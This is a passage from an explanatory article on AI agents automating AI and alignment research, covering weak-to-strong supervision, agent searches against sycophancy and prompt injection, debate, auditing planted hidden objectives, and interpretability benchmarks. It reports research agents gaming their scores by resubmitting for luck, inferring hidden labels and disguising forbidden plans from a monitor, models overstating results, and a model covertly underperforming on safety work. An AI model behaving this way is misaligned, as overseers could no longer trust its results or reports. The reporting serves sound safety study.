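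The researchers then tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents, which is necessary for progress to speed itself up. They put the version from halfway through the run in charge of the outer cycle and compared it with the commercial agent. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers call this inconclusive. Although the scoring was exact, it would have cost too much to do the additional runs that might have settled the question.

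Epoch AI set a more ambitious task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Their methods could be scored numerically, but each trial required an experiment, and the models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. These results count against any simple reading of Wei's law, because the models had a measurable target and a known solution existed.

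*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research and let them decide how to answer. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the outcome resembles what METR found in software, where agents could write working code that an expert would not accept.

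Together, the three studies suggest that agents do best when trials take few resources and are scored quickly. But the studies used different models and budgets, and their goals varied widely in difficulty. Improving a search program may simply be easier than inventing a training method.

### What else comes with an easy check

Fields where answers are easy to check usually have other advantages too. In mathematics and programming, Toner notes, step-by-step reasoning helps, AI companies employ many people who understand the subject, and coding assistants make a lot of money. The internet also holds vast amounts of code to learn from. She still considers automatic marking the main reason for AI's progress in these fields, because it lets developers train for as long as they have computing power. But lacking one of the other advantages can hold a field back. RNA structure prediction, for example,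 had a blind test and a score but too few known structures.

Wei's evidence can't separate these causes. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. He adds that a benchmark without his first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. His sample therefore contains hardly any tasks that are hard to check, so it can't show whether AI does worse on them. Researchers also tend to choose benchmarks that look slightly too hard for current systems, which makes early success more likely.

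Some invented numbers show how misleading a simple comparison could be:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | AI solves 72 of 80 | AI solves 18 of 20 |
| Poorly funded | AI solves 4 of 20 | AI solves 16 of 80 |
| All tasks | 76 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Nobody has collected the real figures, but they could look like this hypothetical example. AI solves 90 percent of well-funded tasks and 20 percent of the others, whether or not the tasks are easy to check. Overall, it still solves more than twice as many of the easily checked tasks, because more of them are well funded.

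Comparing tasks with equal funding would not settle how much ease of checking contributes to automation, because investors may fund some tasks for being easy to check. Some of the effect of funding would then be due to ease of checking.

A proper test would start with a list of tasks that includes many outside the usual benchmarks. People who don't know how well AI does on these tasks would rate each task on Wei's five properties and record its data, funding and cost per trial. They would also need a rule for which tasks are "possible to solve", for example that a person has already done them. Researchers would publish their predictions, set a deadline and report every failure. They would judge whether AI had succeeded by something other than the score it had trained on, such as the opinion of the people who need the work.

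Researchers could isolate the effect of the checker more directly by training copies of one model on the same programming problems, with the same amount of computing, and changing only the feedback. One copy would get the full test results, another only a pass or a fail, and a third results with deliberate errors. A separate set of tests and a panel of maintainers would judge the final programs. This would measure how much a better checker helps in programming. To learn whether the answer holds elsewhere, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in fields such as medicine or law, where even the final judgement is slow and experts often disagree.

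## Which alignment problems have AI agents already improved against a score?

Experts often disagree about whether a piece of alignment research has made AI systems any safer, but a few alignment problems do have a numerical score. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents two sets of such problems and let them repeatedly try to raise their scores. The agents scored much higher than human researchers did, but not all of the improvement carried over beyond the tests they had optimised for.

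### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. If they train such a system by marking its answers, some marks will be wrong, and the system may learn the mistakes. Nobody can test this directly yet, so OpenAI researchers proposed a substitute in 2023. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a small language model takes the person's place and labels a set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do better than the smaller one.

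Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and "method" is the large model's accuracy when it trains only on the small model's labels. If these are 60, 80 and 75 percent, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. EleutherAI points out that a large model that copies the small one exactly, including its mistakes, scores 0. A good method must therefore keep the large model from fitting the small model's labels too closely.

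Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, which researchers have because they use tasks that people can already do. People supervising a system far beyond their own abilities would not have correct labels, so they would have to trust that a method developed on easier tasks still worked.

### Nine agents and a gap of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The student has about eight times as many parameters as the teacher. Both are open models, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Some test examples came from the same collections as the training data and some from different ones.

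Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another only on those the teacher was confident about. A third used the student's own untrained judgements, and the last taught the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

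The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. FunSearch's separate islands guard against this convergence. A fixed workflow also hurt the agents' performance, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea using less compute.

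Many of the resulting methods are simple. One trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most sure of, then continues more gently on all of them, and has a PGR of 0.68. Another corrects the labels before training on them and has a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines that with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better, the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is right 60 percent of the time on such examples. By Bayes's rule, the corrected probability for A is

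$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then uses the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried two of the agents' methods on two tasks they had set aside, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct and whether pieces of code are. They could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The runner-up had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the student's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

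The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they chose methods by their test-set scores, which biases the winning score upwards. Still, this selection can hardly explain a PGR of 0.94 on a different task.

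The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a trial of the best method, but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to carry over, but not how the best one would have done.

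Wen and colleagues blame the large model's predictions, which were not confident enough on this data to correct many labels. In the example above, a student that gave A only a 50 percent chance would have ended up at 40 percent, and the teacher's choice would have stood. The researchers had asked the model for a one-letter answer, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have made its predictions more confident. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

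Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it is a well-defined task with a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are much less neat. But if the agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train models to judge less clear-cut work.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Four months later, some of the same researchers turned to problems closer to the work AI companies do before a release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures in a model's behavior: deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Each failure had a specific definition. For example, a sycophantic model gives up a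 correct answer because the user believes something else, and a model vulnerable to prompt injection obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading.

They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks show whether a fix works. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on fuzzy tasks, by contrast, agents' mistakes will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

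For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. The search then went as follows:

1. Four agents survey the published research on the failure.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel. Each one proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
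4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result on a leaderboard that all five agents can read. The agents then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

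The baseline is the original model's score, and a perfect score is 1. A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the gap. The formula resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score instead of another model's score.

The researchers combined the three benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which is the cube root of their product. This keeps an agent from winning by doing very well on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. If the last fraction is 0.1 instead, the geometric mean is 0.43, which still ranks below a method that closes half the gap on all three benchmarks.

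Anthropic reports that the best methods' share of the gap closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. Most of these methods refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals used a published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Did the models really behave better?

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. On all ten, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested the model in a new setting, as an agent using tools. For power seeking, it used other games from a benchmark that the agents had already been optimising for. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

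A further test used Petri, an auditing tool. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario meant to provoke the bad behaviour and converses with the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst thing the tested model did from 1 to 10 (most harmful). The agents' methods lowered the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. This is the best evidence in the study, since nobody had used Petri to choose between the methods. But the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models and may share blind spots.

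An appendix to an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compares the audit ratings of methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower ratings are better.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
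| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audit ratings came in the lower half. Between the middle and the top, benchmark scores kept rising but audit ratings hardly changed, much as Gao and colleagues' gold score levelled off while the proxy score climbed. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefit stops or becomes too small to detect.

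The agents needed several benchmarks to find methods that also worked on tests they had not seen. When a team working on prompt injection could see only one benchmark, its winning method closed 71 percent of the gap there. On two unseen benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent and −12 percent, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three larger teams worked on preventing jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark. All three raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on unseen tests was close to zero.

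A model could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing every request, because it would then never help with a harmful one. Some methods made models refuse much more often. One left the model answering only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the researchers required 58 percent.

The same shortcut appeared in a much bigger run, where 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 would be perfect. Another scored 48.0 but failed the check on how often the model refused harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed that one. Without that check, the agents would have more than doubled their best score by making the model less useful.

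### What the capability check let through

A method could also make a model safer by making it worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school math problems and 200 prompts with exact instructions, such as a word limit. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

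That rule is lenient for such small tests. If a model gets about 70 percent on 200 questions, the interval extends just over 6 points each way, so the score can fall by more than 12 points before the two intervals separate. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

General knowledge held up well, but the ability to follow instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The winning method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Any single drop might be noise, but a decline in instruction following with all ten methods is hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic nevertheless says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The later version of the study has the more careful wording that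 the methods "largely" preserve capabilities.

The instruction test matters because resisting a user's pressure can conflict with following the user's instructions. A model that has learned to ignore a misleading sentence in a prompt may also ignore a request to answer in three lines. To prevent this, some agents also trained the model on harmless instructions.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

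For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 specialists with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the failures. The specialists had up to eight hours to devise each method. They produced 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures, which the research team implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead.

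The specialists, however, never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. This is a severe handicap under a geometric mean, because a method that fails to improve one benchmark gets zero, and a person who can't run the method can't tell that it failed. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would let the specialists see their results and try again.

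Anthropic's chart for deception makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it is. It shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and people closing 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Those two methods also share the central idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. The agent's method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. One might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the other that Canberra is. The model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it can't succeed just by contradicting the user.

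Starting from a human idea made no difference either. The researchers compared 30 runs that began from a specialist's proposal with 30 that did not, and the scores were similar. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, five agents given five different human proposals all moved to the same family of methods within about 20 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the specialists received $150 an hour, so on problems like these it is cheaper to run many trials than to pay a specialist for a good starting idea.

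### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

So far a strong model had been improving weak ones, but an AI company would also like to use its current model to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so the successor was only slightly more capable.

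The agent could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72 percent.

This went much better than the earlier trial on Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent could search on the large model itself instead of transferring a method from a small one. But the agent was now optimizing for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the 65 percent probably makes the result look better than it is. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to handle much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues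 also did not test whether the improvement lasts through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

### Research agents that cheat

Agents in both studies hacked their rewards. In the weak-to-strong experiments, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it stopped using the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which is a sensible way to check code but doesn't show how to supervise a model whose work people can't test. Other agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest, or worked out some of the hidden labels from the scores the server returned.

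Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Test data from a different source didn't expose the shortcuts because it contained the same patterns. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

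To guard against this, Chen and colleagues had their agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions. The agents never saw the test questions, so they had no labels to work out. Afterwards a monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a winning method.

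Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but the true rate may be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for detecting reward hacks in the records of AI research agents, reports that every monitor it tested missed many of the hacks. It also reports that the organisers of PostTrainBench, a public contest in which agents train language models, had to re-audit their leaderboard after agents built training data around the test questions and submitted models that someone else had already trained.

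Telling agents not to cheat has little effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that an agent is free to ignore. A large gap between the agent's public score and its score on hidden data shows that it took the shortcut. An instruction not to cheat lowered the average cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents still cheated more than half the time. That rate isn't comparable with the 2.4 percent in the ten-failure study, because the *BAITBENCH* tasks are designed to tempt agents. But the result suggests that the study's low rate came more from what the agents were unable to do than from the rules in their briefing.

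## Which other alignment problems could be given a checker?

Anthropic's agents could hill-climb on sycophancy and jailbreaks because other researchers had already built benchmarks for them. Many alignment problems have no such benchmarks. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for turning the field's conceptual problems into measurable tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) finds small benchmarks for particular parts of safety research but no large one that covers the field. A new checker could use a proof, a planted answer, an expensive measurement, or expert judgement.

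### Proofs about debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two such systems would argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who might not be able to answer the question alone but could still see which side's argument fails.

Suppose the two systems disagree about the sum of a million numbers. The judge asks each for the totals of the first and second halves of the list. A system whose overall total is wrong must also get at least one half wrong, or its halves won't add up to its total. The debate then moves to a half where the systems disagree. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up, having done a few dozen additions instead of a million.

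Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. But the honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. Google DeepMind has published a Lean proof that one of these debates works as intended.

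A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into many plausible steps, so that neither side can find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, describes a debate protocol that lets the honest side win with about as much effort as its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

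Experiments with debate have been encouraging on easy material. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read. People answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after a debate between models that had the text. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had verified, which is impossible when the question is whether a future AI system will be safe.

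Another way to help a judge is to train a model to write answers that are easy to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tests this on school mathematics. A strong model wrote either correct solutions or deliberately wrong ones, and earned a reward when a much weaker model rated them convincing. The weak model then trained on these solutions so that the same trick would no longer fool it. This raised accuracy only half as much as rewarding correctness alone, but the solutions stayed easy for people to judge. When the strong model was rewarded for correctness alone, people short of time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions. Training the weak model requires the right answers, so the method doesn't yet help with problems where nobody has them.

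Alignment research constantly requires combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can settle how to do this. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all miss the same models, it is one in ten. A debate can check each test separately and still leave the judge unable to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

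### Proofs about a network and its surroundings

Other researchers want to prove something about a particular AI system. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the type of network behind most language models. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, and the network is right on about 99.9 percent of them.

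Nobody could try every input to a large language model, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs. They examined the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and found that the network attends most to the largest number in the input and then copies it. A proof based on this has to check only about 262,000 combinations of three numbers, and it guarantees an accuracy of about 95 percent. Even shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

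The weights also contain noise with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about this noise at every step, and these allowances add up. In a network with a hundred layers, they could easily make the guarantee worthless. The task, picking the largest of four numbers, was also unusually easy to define, whereas no formula defines a harmful answer from a chatbot.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that modelled world. For an insulin pump, the specification might be that the patient's blood sugar never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The world model would be a set of equations for how the body responds to food and insulin.

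Such a proof would be only as good as the equations. If they don't cover a patient who runs a marathon, the pump could satisfy the theorem and still cause harm. The specification may also omit something important, as a formal statement in Lean can. Supporters of the programme reply that the model can allow for a wide range of responses, and that a simpler program can take over when sensors detect a response outside that range. This is a good answer for a pump, but nobody has equations for what millions of people will do after reading what an AI system writes to them.

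The proofs so far cover much smaller systems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 units each that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof doesn't show that the two aircraft would miss each other, because that depends on how they fly.

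### Hidden objectives that researchers plant

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether the model is sound or the search missed something. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting a flaw themselves, as Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model documents about 52 invented biases in the reward models that score chatbots during training, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also began to exploit the others, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

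Four teams that knew none of this had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to Claude agents (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled many parallel investigations found it 42 percent of the time.

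One puzzle is too few to compare auditing methods. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its hidden behaviour. An auditing agent investigates each model and submits a description of the behaviour it suspects, and a judge with the answer key decides whether the description matches. The agent's score is the percentage of its descriptions that match.

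This score doesn't penalise false alarms, because every model on the list has a flaw. Suppose the same agent would report a flaw in 5 percent of sound models, and only 20 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective. The agent would catch 8 of the 20 and wrongly accuse 49 sound models, so about one accusation in seven would be right. Adding untouched models to the benchmark would show how often the agent raises false alarms.

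It is much harder to tell whether planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on one narrow subject leaves marks in its internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. An auditing tool could score well by detecting these marks, but they would be largely absent if the flaw had developed during broad, ordinary training.

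Researchers who plant a flaw in a model also have a clean copy from before. That copy can help with tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) covers a study by Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that these oracles do significantly worse at auditing without a safe model to build them from. The study tested a worst case, in which the flaws were fully developed, and an oracle built from an early version of a model might still work on a later one. But someone who audits a naturally flawed model can't be sure that any version is clean.

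In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a flaw that nobody had planted. The company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, but about 16 percent when similar work was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI could measure the gap but didn't find its exact cause. In an auditing game, the organisers plant the flaw, so they could have told the investigators whether their explanation was right.

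### Networks with known circuits

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its answers, but an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct explanation in advance. For example, if the program uses 20 of the network's connections and an interpretability method names 25, including 15 of the 20, the method has found 75 percent of the correct connections, and 40 percent of those it named are wrong.

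Tracr's networks are far tidier than trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, uses training to build networks that contain a known circuit but have more realistic weights. *MIB* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, also includes ordinary language models, on tasks where researchers have a good idea of the intermediate steps. In its tests, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for dividing a network's activity into meaningful parts, were no better than the raw activity for locating those steps. Attractive examples might have hidden this weakness. But researchers can't write an answer key for deception, because they understand only a few simple skills of language models well enough to do so.

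### Predicting a network's behaviour without running it

Some failures are too rare to find by testing. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a model fails on one input in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion random inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. But the failure may become much more common if conditions change.

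Jacob Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to estimate such risks from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to learn more about a network's outputs than random testing would reveal for the same amount of computing.

For a single unit, this is easy. Suppose the unit receives a random number from a standard bell curve, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who averaged 10,000 random trials would typically be off by about 0.006. A whole network is harder because each layer changes the distribution of numbers that the next one receives. In symbols, the task is to estimate

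$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right],$$

the average output of a network *M* with weights θ when its inputs *X* are independent random numbers from the bell curve.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that carries a summary of the distribution through the network one layer at a time. It contains averages, measures of how the units vary together and, for greater accuracy, *cumulants* that describe departures from a bell curve. The researchers proved that, for high accuracy and a fixed number of layers, the method needs less computing time than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage also grew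 as the event being estimated became rarer.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the first step in a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. Depth is a problem too. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* the width and *K* the level of detail in the summary. With *K* = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply that limit by 8³, or 512.

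The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem into a public contest in May 2026. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that some of its core problems now seem open to "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", and it encouraged contestants to use language models. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, measures each program's error against an average over a very large number of samples. It then multiplies the error by the share of the computing budget used, with a lower limit so that a poor estimate can't win just because it uses little computing. The final ranking uses new networks that no contestant has seen. In *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), AIcrowd announced networks of 32 layers, four times as many as in the warm-up round, and more than $150,000 in total prizes. ARC warned that a program could cheat by altering the counter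 that measures its computing.

This check works only for events common enough to measure by sampling. Nobody could confirm an estimate of a one-in-a-trillion failure this way, so people would have to trust the method because it had worked on more common events.

ARC also tried to find a formal test for the kind of estimate it wants. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from understanding a network's structure, but it has no exact definition of the term. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling. A program can't search for a proof of this conjecture until "mechanistic" is defined exactly.

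*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid the word "mechanistic". The mean squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/*N* for *N* samples, so the sum of the errors for *N* = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The researchers conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum is finite, which requires only a slight improvement on sampling. If so, an AI system could search for estimators with a finite sum, a purely formal property, and might find mechanistic ones along the way.

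The researchers found such estimators for several kinds of problem. After about six months, just before they were to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture, and the researchers verified the counterexample in Lean. The general conjecture is now very likely false, though the matching sampling principle has not been refuted. The property was also an imperfect proxy, since some methods that merely choose their samples more evenly have it too.

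The work had taken about a person-year, which Hilton and colleagues call a strategic mistake because they could have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing, and preparing for more capable AI systems. The episode supports Wei's law, since an AI system settled part of ARC's problem once ARC had stated that part precisely, but the answer left the researchers without the formal test they wanted.

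### Experts' judgements as an answer key

Choosing what to work on is even harder to check, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a research idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences instead of waiting. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, answering 45 questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

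At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Among revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree with the key on these 77 percent of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the pairs, and agreement on those was 83 percent.

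The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60 percent of the pairs. With so few pairs, a score can be off by about 10 points either way, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Other new models scored near chance.

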